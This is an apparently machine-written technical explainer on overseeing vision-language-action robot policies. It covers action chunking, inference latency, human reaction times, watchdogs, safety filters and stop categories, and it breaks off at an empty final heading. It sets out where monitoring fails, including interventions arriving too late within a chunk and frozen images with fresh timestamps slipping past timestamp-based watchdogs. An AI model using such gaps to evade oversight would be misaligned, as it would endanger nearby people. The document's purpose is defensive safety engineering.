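# Human oversight of vision-language-action robot policies: logging, inspection and intervention at control rates

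## What a vision-language-action policy does and what an overseer can see of it

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot directly. It takes camera images, readings from the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language ("put the cup in the sink"), and outputs the commands that move the arm. Roboticists call any rule that turns sensor readings into the robot's next action a "policy", and here the whole rule is one trained network.

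Google announced RT-2, the first model to be called a vision-language-action model, in July 2023. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, it had billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 35 million in its predecessor, RT-1. Researchers told a robot running RT-2 to move a can of cola to Taylor Swift, and it carried the can towards her photograph, although she appeared in none of the robot data. The model had learned to link her name and face from internet text and pictures earlier in its training. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that now use this design.

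Overseers, the people responsible for such a robot, must know what it is doing and be able to stop or correct it. How much they can know depends on what the network outputs between receiving an image and issuing a command.

### From image to command

Physical Intelligence presented its model π0.7 in April 2026 and described its workings in unusual detail. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of about 5 billion parameters in two parts. The larger part, with 4 billion parameters, is a vision-language model that learned to relate pictures and text before it was trained on any robot data. It receives up to four camera views (front, both wrists, sometimes rear), up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced one second apart, the joint readings and a text prompt. An encoder turns all of this into long lists of numbers, which the network's layers combine into further lists.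 These intermediate numbers are the policy's activations. They have no labels to identify them as, for example, "cup" or a position in centimetres.

The smaller part, an "action expert" with 860 million parameters, reads those activations and produces the next 50 commands at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) writes the observation at time t as o = [I¹, …, Iⁿ, ℓ, q], where I¹ to Iⁿ are images, ℓ is the instruction and q is the joint configuration. The chunk is A = [a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1)], where H is the number of commands, 50 for π0.7. The policy is a probability distribution p(A | o), so the same observation can yield a different chunk the second time.

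Policies produce the chunk in one of two main ways. The first is to predict commands as tokens, as a chatbot predicts text. OpenVLA, an open model, divides the continuous range of each movement into steps, assigns each step a token and predicts the tokens one at a time. *FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a later scheme called FAST first compresses the chunk with a frequency transform, so it needs far fewer tokens.

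The other way is flow matching, which π0.7 uses. The action expert starts from a chunk of random noise, A₀. In training, it learned a velocity v, which gives the direction to shift a partly noisy chunk to bring it closer to what a human demonstrator did. At run time, π0.7 applies this correction in five steps, A(τ+δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), τ, o), as τ goes from 0 to 1. Starting from random noise lets the network produce one route when demonstrators took different ones. If some reached round a bowl on the left and others on the right, a network that learned the average would steer into the bowl.

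A token policy assigns a probability to every token, which an overseer can log as a crude measure of confidence. A flow-matching policy doesn't directly produce a comparable number.

The robot then carries out only part of the chunk. π0.7 executes the first 15 or 25 commands, a number called the execution horizon, before a new chunk based on newer images replaces the rest. A simple controller turns each command into motor effort. If an arm receives 50 commands a second and executes 25 from each chunk, the network makes two predictions a second. Each prediction covers one second of movement, so half of it is never executed. In one minute, the arm executes 3,000 commands from 120 chunks.

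Published figures often leave unclear whether they give the control rate or the speed of the network. Ai and colleagues run most of their robots at a control rate of 50 Hz and the heavier UR5e industrial arms at 20 Hz. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a small model that needs less than a gigabyte of memory on one consumer graphics card. The 32 Hz in its subtitle seems more likely to be the speed of the network. Nature Will (2026) announced a much larger model, with 50 billion parameters and a 100-millisecond control loop, in a press release without test results.

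Most policies in use in 2026 belong to one of three families. The first, which includes OpenVLA and π0-FAST, emits tokens. The second generates continuous chunks by flow matching or the closely related diffusion method. It includes Physical Intelligence's π0, π0.5 and π0.7, the compact SmolVLA, and Nvidia's GR00T line for humanoids; NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 in April with a licence for commercial use. The third family is world-action models. DreamZero, for instance, predicts future video together with the commands, and an overseer can watch that video. Fast-WAM, as Li and colleagues describe it, also learns from video but skips the prediction when it runs, so it gives the overseer no video to watch.

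### What a staged program puts on record

Conventional robot software splits a task into stages. For "pick up the cup", a perception stage finds the cup in the image and estimates its position, a planning stage chooses a grasp and a path that avoids the other dishes, and a control stage follows the path and measures how far the arm strays from it. Each stage passes its result to the next in a form that an engineer can inspect. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) illustrate such forms with a mug in their survey of the field, *Physical AI*: a mask marking the mug's pixels, a partial 3D point cloud, joint and touch measurements, and a task record that lists "grasp attempted" separately from "secure grasp confirmed".

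They also imagine a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late. With a staged program the engineer can look. If the mask lies on the wrong mug, perception failed; if the mask is right and the planned grasp misses the handle, planning did. A VLA policy can fail for any of the same reasons, but it need not leave behind:

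- a list or mask of the objects in the scene, or an estimate of where they are
- the grasp it is attempting
- a path to the goal, beyond the second or so that one chunk covers
- a record of which steps are finished and whether each one worked

An engineer can run a separate object detector beside the policy, and Gao and colleagues point out that learned models can also produce masks and task records. But a detector's mask shows what the detector found, and the policy's commands may have depended on something else in the image. Staged programs were never fully transparent either, since a mask that is easy to read can still be wrong.

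An overseer can see all of the policy's inputs, including the camera feed, but the feed does not show which part of it influenced the policy's output. The overseer can also see the exact commands, and the unexecuted part of an action chunk gives a short preview of where the arm is heading. The activations hold far more information, but they are raw numbers that nobody can read without a further tool.

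Some designs add a fourth, in words or pictures. In Hi Robot, a slower model rewrites the user's request as a short command, such as "pick up one slice of tomato", and repeats this every second or whenever the user speaks. π0.7 accepts similar subtask text and also subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Both are optional inputs to the part that moves the arm, so they show what target it received but not how, or whether, it will reach that target. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for text, noting that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. Other policies write out longer reasoning before they act, but the text may not match the movement.

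Access to these signals depends partly on commercial arrangements. On October 13, 2026, two companies, Generalist and Physical Intelligence, opened waiting lists for their best models as paid online services. According to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry*, the customer sends photos and other sensor data and gets back a list of actions, without access to the model's internals. Most of the early applications in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), including robots in Japan and Switzerland, ran this way, some with network trouble. An overseer at such a site can see the inputs and commands, but not the activations unless a contract with the provider grants access to them.

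### How often these policies fail

These robots still need someone to watch them because they often fail at unfamiliar tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks that appeared in training, but falls to between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, gives lower rates for models from a couple of years earlier: 80–90% on seen tasks and 30–60% on unseen ones.

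The π0.7 figures are Physical Intelligence's measurements of its own product, and the company admits that its dataset is so large that it cannot always tell what counts as unseen. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement accompanying the paper, describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. A later search of the training data found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer.

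Other laboratories have measured the older, openly available π0.5, but usually as a baseline for their own method, so their results call for some caution. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports an average of 61.4% over four real-robot tasks, ranging from 33.3% for pushing a T-shaped block into place to 85%. In *FreshVLA* (2026), after training on 30 demonstrations per task, π0.5 scores 76.7% and the new method 84.2%. Samples tend to be small. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports an average of 92.5% on short, familiar tasks, but with only ten attempts per task, one lucky grasp raises a task's score by ten points.

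In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the developer's influence from policy evaluation. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks and made 612 blind pairwise comparisons of policies. This gives a more trustworthy ranking, but not a failure rate that a factory could use for planning.

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between failures that an overseer would treat very differently. An arm that hovers over the table until time runs out and an arm that sweeps a glass onto the floor both score zero.

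### LIBERO, and what a simulator leaves out

Attempts on real robots are slow and break things, so much of the research on overseeing these policies uses simulation, especially the LIBERO benchmark. In LIBERO, a simulated arm follows written instructions to handle household objects. Its four commonly used suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks with several steps and is generally considered the hardest. The usual test runs every task 50 times, for 2,000 attempts in all, and TurboVLA succeeded in 1,952 of them, or 97.6%. With scores so close to 100%, LIBERO now hardly distinguishes between good policies. It remains useful for oversight research because anyone can easily produce thousands of labelled successes and failures on it, if necessary by using a weaker policy or tasks held back from training.

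The scores depend on settings that headline figures omit. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varied the control rate, which is normally 20 Hz. At 100 Hz, π0.5 still succeeded in 92.9% of attempts when it could replace its chunks before finishing them, but in only 49.0% when it had to execute every chunk to the end.

The most important limitation here, which the same study identifies, is that LIBERO is quasistatic. Objects stay put unless the robot moves them, so no action can come too late. A stop that arrives two seconds after the mistake does no harm in LIBERO, but in a kitchen the pan may already be on the floor. Tests on a physical arm in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) suggest how much this limitation hides. The baseline policy succeeded in 61.3% of attempts at two static tasks and 28.8% at two dynamic ones, with 40 attempts per task. LIBERO also has no bystanders,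 worn grippers or dropped network connections. A monitoring method that works there has passed a first test, but its timing is still unproven.

### Recording, inspecting, intervening

Overseeing a VLA-driven robot involves recording, inspecting and intervening. Recording means keeping the inputs, predictions and commands of each rollout (one attempt at one task, from start to success, failure or timeout) so that someone can reconstruct it later. Inspecting means using those signals to work out what the policy is about to do or why it acted as it did. Some inspection happens live and some long afterwards. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, traces failures to the training demonstrations that contributed most to them. Intervening means changing what the robot does by stopping it, giving it a new instruction or replacing its commands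 with a person's.

A person can intervene in two ways. One is to approve each action before it happens. For the arm with 50 commands a second, the person would have 20 milliseconds per command, or half a second per chunk, which is too little time to look, judge and answer. Approving subtasks is conceivable on a slow robot, but the skills in Hi Robot's training data mostly last one to three seconds, and a person confirming something every two seconds could just as well steer the robot directly. Approving the whole task is easy, but the approval comes before anything has gone wrong. Some of π0.7's kitchen tasks take up to five minutes, so one approval at the start would cover as many as 15,000 commands.

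The alternative to approval is to let the robot run, watch it and step in when needed, and nearly every method for these policies assumes this. In SAFE, for example, when a score computed from the activations crosses a threshold, either the task ends or a person takes control. The two arrangements differ most when the person is absent or distracted. An unanswered approval request leaves the arm still, whereas an arm that is only being watched keeps moving and executes a hundred commands if the overseer glances away for two seconds.

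## Working out how much time a person has to act

Whether an overseer can step in before harm occurs depends on how long the policy takes to respond to a change in the scene and how long a person takes to notice a mistake, decide what to do and get a command to the arm. Engineers can calculate the first delay from a few published numbers. They have to measure the second at their own site, but studies of people watching robots give a rough estimate.

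### Control period, latency and execution time

The control period is the time between two consecutive commands. It equals 1/f, where f is the control rate, so an arm that receives 50 commands a second has a control period of 20 ms.

Inference latency, L, is the time from when the robot's computer sends an observation to when it receives the predicted commands. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the neural network's computation, data transfer over the network, image processing and other overheads in this time.

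The execution time, E, is the execution horizon multiplied by the control period. For 25 commands at 20 ms each, it is 500 ms.

The running example uses a latency of 76 ms, which Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) measured in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* by running the model π0.5 on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. This figure covers only the neural network's computation. When they timed the whole path, using a method that raised the computation to 97 ms, the total was 109 ms for a fixed robot and 139 ms for a mobile one. The mobile robot's small portable computer took longer to resize images, and its network connection was slower. About 30% of its delay arose outside the neural network, so anyone who takes a latency figure from a paper should check what it covers.

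### Pausing between chunks or predicting ahead

A prediction that takes 76 ms does not fit into a 20 ms control period. The simplest solution is synchronous inference, in which the arm executes 25 commands, stops, sends a new observation and waits for the next chunk. Each cycle lasts 576 ms, and the arm stands still for 13% of it. Black and colleagues point out that the pauses slow the robot down and also make its motion differ from the demonstrations in its training data, which have no such regular pauses.

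In asynchronous inference, the computer starts the next prediction while the arm is still executing the current chunk. The arm never has to wait, but during the 76 ms it completes three more commands from the old chunk, which are based on an older image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, identify this mismatch as a separate cause of failure and train the policy with random delays so that it learns to handle them.

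Two successive chunks may also follow different routes. Black and colleagues describe a case where the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Switching between them partway through makes the arm jerk violently, and averaging them may not give a usable path either. When they added 100 ms of delay on real robots, the methods that averaged chunks made the arms oscillate so badly that they triggered the robots' protective stop.

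Their own solution, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works as follows in the set-up with 50 predicted commands and an execution horizon of 25:

1. Once the arm has executed 25 commands since the last prediction began, the computer takes the newest observation and starts another prediction.
2. It estimates the coming delay from the longest of the last ten, typically about six commands over a local network.
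3. It fixes the first six commands of the new chunk to the values in the old chunk, because the arm will have executed them by the time the prediction arrives.
4. The flow-matching process fills in the other 44, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph to match its surroundings.
5. The controller switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The old chunk also influences commands that the new one could still change. If i is a command's position in the new chunk, counted from 0, H the number of predicted commands, s the execution horizon and d the delay in commands, the strength of this influence is

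W = 1 for i < d,

W = c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1), for d ≤ i < H − s,

W = 0 for the rest.

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the weight is 0.88 for the seventh command, 0.19 for the sixteenth and almost zero for the twenty-fifth. The last 25 commands lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the old chunk does not constrain them.

Black and colleagues tested the method on six two-armed tasks, including striking a match and folding shirts, using 28 hours of robot time. Adding 200 ms of delay did not reduce the method's speed or success, whereas the synchronous robot became steadily less productive as the delay grew.

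The smoother motion has a drawback for an overseer, because those high weights probably keep the first commands that take a new image into account close to the old plan. Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, found that real-time chunking can also narrow the range of responses the policy produces. On RoboMimic, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, existing asynchronous methods kept only about half of the original policy's success. Their own method, which prepares several continuations in advance and uses the latest image to choose between them, kept about 80%.

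### How long the policy takes to react

Lu and colleagues define reaction time as the interval between an event and the robot's response to it. Suppose a cup tips over while the arm is working. If it tips just before the computer sends an observation, the first commands based on the new scene arrive after one latency, L. If it tips just afterwards, the prediction under way does not include the change, so the robot has to wait one cycle for the next observation and then L for the commands based on it.

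An asynchronous robot starts a new prediction every E, and a synchronous one every L + E because it has to wait. The cup can tip at any point in the cycle, so every reaction time between the two extremes is equally likely:

Asynchronous: between L and L + E, on average L + E/2

Synchronous: between L and 2L + E, on average 1.5L + E/2

In the running example, the asynchronous arm reacts after 76 to 576 ms (326 ms on average) and the synchronous arm after 76 to 652 ms (364 ms on average). Predicting ahead saves only 38 ms on average, half the latency, because most of the delay comes from the arm following each chunk for 500 ms. A safety calculation should use the upper limit, since the asynchronous arm takes more than half a second to respond to 15% of events.

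The formula gives the time until a command *could* reflect the change. The motors still have to carry it out, and the policy may produce the wrong response or none. Some designs also have a longer delay than the formula suggests. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts a policy that predicts commands as tokens. Its prediction time varies with the number of tokens, so the system keeps a queue of commands, and new predictions cannot alter the first 400 ms of that queue. An event therefore cannot change the arm's movement for at least 400 ms, even if the prediction finishes sooner.

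Engineers can shorten the reaction time by executing fewer commands from each chunk. Those commands must take at least as long to execute as the latency, or the arm runs out of commands. The minimum in the running example is therefore four commands (80 ms), which would reduce the reaction time to between 76 and 156 ms. However, switching chunks more often makes the arm more likely to jump between different routes, which is why Black and colleagues needed a way to join the chunks.

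The prediction itself can also be faster. In Lu and colleagues' method, the first command is ready after one flow-matching step instead of the usual ten, and the arm starts moving while the network refines the later commands. On the RTX 4090, this reduced average reaction time from 130 to 112 ms for π0.5 and from 180 to 78 ms for X-VLA. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) optimised the code until π0.5 needed only 32 ms for one camera image on the same type of card, and they started each new prediction as soon as the last one finished.

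The table applies the asynchronous formula to these set-ups. The figures for Lu and colleagues are for ordinary asynchronous inference, before their improvement.

| Set-up | Latency | Execution time | Range of reaction times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 76 ms | 500 ms | 76–576 ms | 326 ms |
| Black and colleagues, fixed robot, whole path | 109 ms | 500 ms | 109–609 ms | 359 ms |
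| Black and colleagues, mobile robot, whole path | 139 ms | 500 ms | 139–639 ms | 389 ms |
| Lu and colleagues, RTX 4090, 3 commands at 30 Hz | 80 ms | 100 ms | 80–180 ms | 130 ms |
| Lu and colleagues, cheaper RTX 4060, 10 commands at 30 Hz | 303 ms | 333 ms | 303–637 ms | 470 ms |
| Tang and colleagues, RTX 4090, continuous prediction | 32 ms | 32 ms | 32–65 ms | 48 ms |

### How long a person takes

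People respond fastest when they are waiting for a known signal and have only one thing to do. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* cites average reaction times of 250 ms for a visual signal, 170 ms for a sound and 150 ms for a touch. In 250 ms, the arm in the running example receives 12 commands. These figures are a lower limit for an overseer, who has to recognise a mistake in a moving scene without knowing when it will come or what it will look like.

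The experiment in *Mirror Eyes* (2025) comes closer to that job. Its 33 participants watched a robot and said "stop" when it made a mistake. The robot's eyes showed where it was looking, and in one condition they also displayed a mirror image of the object it was looking at. When the robot's first action was wrong, participants stopped it after an average of 5.5 seconds with the plain eyes and 4.7 seconds with the mirror image. The fastest took 2.4 seconds and the slowest 12.7.

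Those times overstate how long people take to react, because the clock started when the software called the action, before anyone could see that it was wrong. The spread is still informative, because a system designed around the average participant would have been far too fast for the slowest one.

Noticing an error may account for little of the delay before a person acts. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) reports a case study in which five participants' faces began to react, on average, 0.02 seconds before the point that the researchers had marked as the start of the error. The standard deviation was 2.2 seconds, so some reactions came well before the error and others well after it. A change of expression doesn't stop a robot, and software that watched the faces for such reactions detected the errors about six seconds late.

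Deciding can take much longer, sometimes for good reason. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports on people who supervised a mobile robot as it explored an area. Novices tended to wait for an obvious sign, such as the robot standing still. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. The arm in the running example would receive between 500 and 1,000 commands during such a wait. VLA policies also recover from some mistakes. Black and colleagues observed that π0.5 generally tries again after a failed attempt, so an overseer who intervenes at the first fumble will interrupt many tasks that would have succeeded. Waiting does little harm when a gripper has missed a towel, but if the arm is pushing a glass towards the edge of the table, the glass may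 fall and break.

The equipment between the person and the robot can add further delay. Someone standing beside the arm sees it directly, but a remote overseer sees video that has been captured, compressed and sent over a network, and the stop command has to travel back. Black and colleagues measured network times of 7 ms for the fixed robot and 21 ms for the mobile one, but these were for wired connections within a building and did not include video for a person. They also ran tests with 100 and 200 ms of added delay, partly to imitate a distant cloud server. A site can measure its own video delay by pointing the robot's camera at a running clock and photographing the clock and the overseer's screen together.

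The person's total delay is the sum of these parts:

T = video + noticing + deciding + acting + network

One second is a convenient assumption for T. It could include 100 ms for the video, 250 ms for a basic visual reaction, 600 ms to judge the situation and reach the button, and 50 ms for the command to reach the robot. All of these except the 250 ms are guesses. An alert person with a finger on the button might be faster, but the *Mirror Eyes* results suggest that one second is optimistic for most people.

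If the overseer needs one second to respond, the controller sends 50 commands in that time, from two successive chunks. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre before braking starts, or a metre if the overseer needs two seconds. Engineers must also allow for the braking distance when they set safe separations.

Showing the overseer the predicted path on a screen is of limited help. The arm is due to carry out at most half a second of that path, which is half the time the person needs, and the next chunk may change the rest.

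### Would faster inference solve the problem?

Inference has become much faster, and one could argue that this will remove the time limit on human oversight. Tang and colleagues' work is a good test because their synchronous comparison uses the same example of 25 commands at 50 Hz. When the robot predicted continuously, its longest reaction time on three graphics cards fell from 546–565 ms to 46–65 ms. In table tennis against a person, it returned 11 of 20 serves, while the synchronous version returned none.

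A policy that reacts this quickly can handle some disturbances before an overseer would notice them, so a person has to step in less often. Speed also helps when a person corrects the robot through the policy, for example by saying "put it down". In the running example, the policy adds 76 to 576 ms to the person's one second, so the hand travels 54 to 79 centimetres before the first commands that reflect the new instruction arrive. Continuous prediction would save up to half a second.

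Lower latency does not shorten the second a person takes to react. Even with zero latency, the controller would send 50 commands before a stop arrived. Lower latency also doesn't help when the policy misunderstands the task. If it has mistaken the wrong mug for the right one, a newer image of the same mug will probably lead to the same mistake sooner.

Faster inference can leave the overseer with less time. Tang and colleagues merged neighbouring commands so that the arm performed the same movements 1.5 to 2 times as fast, mostly without losing accuracy. At double speed, the hand in the running example moves a metre in the second allowed for the overseer to respond. With a new prediction about every 32 ms, any preview on the screen would also change about 30 times a second. In the table tennis experiment, the robot missed nine serves, and no overseer could have corrected the stroke in time.

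### Which decisions leave enough time

The table compares the assumed one-second response with the length of each thing a person might want to decide about. The subtask range of one to three seconds comes from Hi Robot's training data. Some steps take longer. Black and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for lighting a candle in five steps, an average of eight seconds a step. Time limits for whole tasks in their experiments ranged from 40 seconds to five minutes.

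| Decision about | How long it lasts | Time left after one second | What a person can do while the arm keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 20 ms | None | Nothing |
| The executed part of one chunk | 500 ms | None | Nothing |
| One subtask | Usually 1–3 s, sometimes about 8 s | 0–2 s, sometimes about 7 s | Stop or correct it, if the mistake shows early |
| The whole task | 40 s to 5 min | 39 s to almost 5 min | Cancel it, change the instruction or take over |

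Harm that develops within one or two chunks needs an automatic response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, says the same of many contacts, collisions and losses of balance, because people respond too slowly. It recommends leaving people the decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to authorise a task or how to recover from a failure. It also recommends testing takeover times under realistic workloads and communication delays. An overseer watching four robots may need much longer than one second to take over.

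To stop the arm, the controller also has to discard the commands already in the queue. If a stop only prevents new predictions, an arm with a queue like the one Lee and colleagues use could keep moving for another 400 ms.

The subtask row is the least certain, because the time left depends on when the mistake becomes visible. If the arm reaches for the wrong cup at the start of a three-second movement, the overseer has about two seconds to spare. If the cup slips from the gripper half a second before the end, the movement ends before the stop arrives.

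## Setting automatic limits and stops that do not wait for a person

Engineers put automatic protection between the policy and the motors to guard against harm that develops too fast for a person to prevent. This protection compares each command with a fixed limit, checks how old the command is, or changes it just enough to make it safe. Engineers also install a stop that works even if the policy and its computer have failed.

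### Limits on position, speed and force

A position limit keeps each joint, or the hand, within a permitted range, so the arm can't reach over an aisle where people walk. A speed limit restricts how far the hand can move per command. At 50 commands a second, a limit of 0.5 m/s allows 10 mm per command. If the policy outputs a 40 mm movement, the software can shorten it or reject it and stop the arm. A force limit stops the arm from continuing to push when it meets resistance.

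ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, makes several such limits safety functions, meaning functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the standard's 2025 edition with the one from 2011. The new edition has separate provisions for monitoring speed, restricting the robot's space in software, and limiting stopping time and distance. It also divides robots into Class I, which covers arms with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a speed of no more than 250 mm/s, and Class II, which covers all others. Safety functions must reach at least performance level b on Class I robots and level d on Class II robots, on a scale from a to e where e means the lowest probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

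Code that shortens commands on the policy's own computer doesn't meet that requirement, because a crash could disable both the policy and the limit. Such code is still a simple first check, but it can make the robot worse at its job. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed rule that clipped and smoothed the movements of the π0 policy in LIBERO. Success fell from 93.0% to 82.2% with no other faults present. One likely reason is that clipping a movement leaves the arm out of position for the rest of the action chunk.

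### Watchdogs for late and stale commands

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the robot stops.

With action chunks, the controller can keep taking commands from its queue after the policy has failed, so checking for a command every 20 ms is not enough. In the running example, the arm normally switches to a new chunk no later than 576 ms after the computer sent the image used to generate the old one. If the new chunk never arrives, the old one can keep the arm moving until 1,000 ms after that image was sent. The watchdog should also check the age of the image on which each command depends. A limit below 576 ms would stop the arm during normal operation, but 650 ms would leave some room for delays and prevent the last 350 ms of movement, up to 17.5 cm at 0.5 m/s.

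Stop signals need a watchdog too. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) supervised a Unitree G1 humanoid over a wireless link with PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and times its arrival. Messages normally took 30 to 39 ms, and the watchdog allowed up to 192 ms. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

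Watchdog timers depend on correct timestamps. If faulty camera software keeps sending the same image with new timestamps, the watchdog will accept every command based on that image.

### Checking that the images match the movement

ActFovea addresses this problem by comparing the camera images with the robot's own motion. It leaves the policy unchanged and works as follows:

1. From the joint readings and recent commands, it calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and which way it should be moving.
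2. It locates the gripper in the actual image and compares the two. It also checks the timestamps, looks for expected movement that is missing and tests whether the picture repeats an earlier one.
3. It combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 1, and fixed rules identify the likely type of disturbance.
4. If recovery seems possible, it can correct the images, for example by shifting a late one to match the arm's present position. It then checks the direction, size and smoothness of the resulting chunk, and may slow the movement or execute fewer commands before the next prediction.
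5. If the images remain stale, it gives up on the task and starts a bounded safe-failure procedure. The arm may make one small backward movement, limited in size, and then holds still. The gripper keeps its last command, so it doesn't let go of an object.

Yu and colleagues tested this with π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 attempts for each method and condition. The table gives success rates for ActFovea and two simpler methods. One predicts a new chunk more often, and the other holds the arm still whenever an image is too old or repeats.

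| Condition | π0 alone | More frequent prediction | Hold on old images | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 93.0% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Commands drift off course | 83.1% | 89.9% | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Pattern covers part of the images | 49.3% | 32.4% | 48.5% | 90.3% |

A strict rule about image age can make a robot useless. The images were always three frames late, so the hold never ended and the score was zero, even though π0 could do most of the tasks with late images. For drifting commands, more frequent prediction worked almost as well as ActFovea and is much simpler.

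In a further test, the cameras repeated one frozen image until the attempt ended. ActFovea brought all 2,000 attempts to a safe failure. After ActFovea detected the frozen image, the arm executed two more commands on average, compared with 259 without the hold and safe-failure procedure, or 0.1 seconds instead of 13 at LIBERO's usual 20 Hz. π0 alone completed 3% of the tasks despite the frozen image and ActFovea completed none, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

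These counts begin at detection, so they omit any movement before it. Yu and colleagues also scored the simple hold as 100% "unprotected" because it never formally ended an attempt, although it held the arm still at 97% of the policy's predictions. The scores therefore overstate the gap between the two methods. The researchers ran all the tests in simulation, with disturbances they had designed, and they don't claim that the procedure prevents collisions. A real arm could hit something even during a small backward movement.

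### Filters that change a command

A safety filter alters a command only if it would take the robot out of a set of safe states. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero at its boundary and negative outside. If the state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the barrier condition is

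ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −γ h(x), with γ > 0.

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes under the command. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it can approach zero without becoming negative. At each control step, the filter takes the policy's command and finds the nearest one that meets the condition:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

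If h is the distance between the hand and a glass cabinet and γ is 2 per second, the hand can approach at no more than 2h per second. That limit is 0.5 m/s at 25 cm and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm, and the hand must stop before it touches the glass. The filter leaves movements along the cabinet or away from it unchanged. Yu and colleagues cite VLSA, a 2025 system that places such a filter after a VLA policy to prevent collisions.

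People are harder to handle than cabinets because they move. If someone half a metre away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the same condition allows the gap to close at only 1 m/s, so the arm would have to retreat at 0.6 m/s, which it may not have the room or power to do. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore bases h on the smallest predicted distance between the person and the robot during a complete stop, in which the robot continues at its current speed for the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant, and a fixed margin has to cover any error in that assumption.

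The mathematical guarantee requires an accurate model, sensors that can observe what matters, fast enough computation and motors that can carry out the correction (*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, 2026). VLA policies may not output the positions of objects or people, so the filter needs its own source for them. In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a knock shifts a robot's camera, making an obstacle appear farther from the planned path than it is. A collision monitor that uses the same position estimate may accept the path, but a proximity sensor mounted elsewhere could still stop the robot.

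### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while equipment such as a light curtain or laser scanner triggers a protective stop automatically when someone enters a monitored area. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 gives the emergency stop a default performance level of c and the protective stop the stricter level d. The protective stop has the stricter level because designers can't rely on someone reaching a button in time, so they treat the emergency stop as a supplement. The 2025 edition also requires a normal stop for uses such as ending a shift, partly so that workers don't use the emergency stop instead.

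Stop categories describe what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | State after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Brakes or friction hold the machine |
| 1 | On while the motors slow the machine, then cut | Brakes or friction hold the machine |
| 2 | On during the stop and afterwards | The motors hold the machine in position |

ISO 13850 permits only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. A protective stop can be category 2 if a separate safety function checks that the robot stays still.

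Manufacturers can certify a category 0 stop because it needs few parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design in which two monitored switches cut the power. Its calculated probability of a dangerous failure is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. Engineers derive such figures from the failure rates of the components and the redundancy between them. Testing a learned policy could hardly provide comparable evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* explains that n independent attempts without a failure establish, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 attempts. Demonstrating the Siemens figure this way would take around 400 million hours without a failure.

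### How far away a person must be

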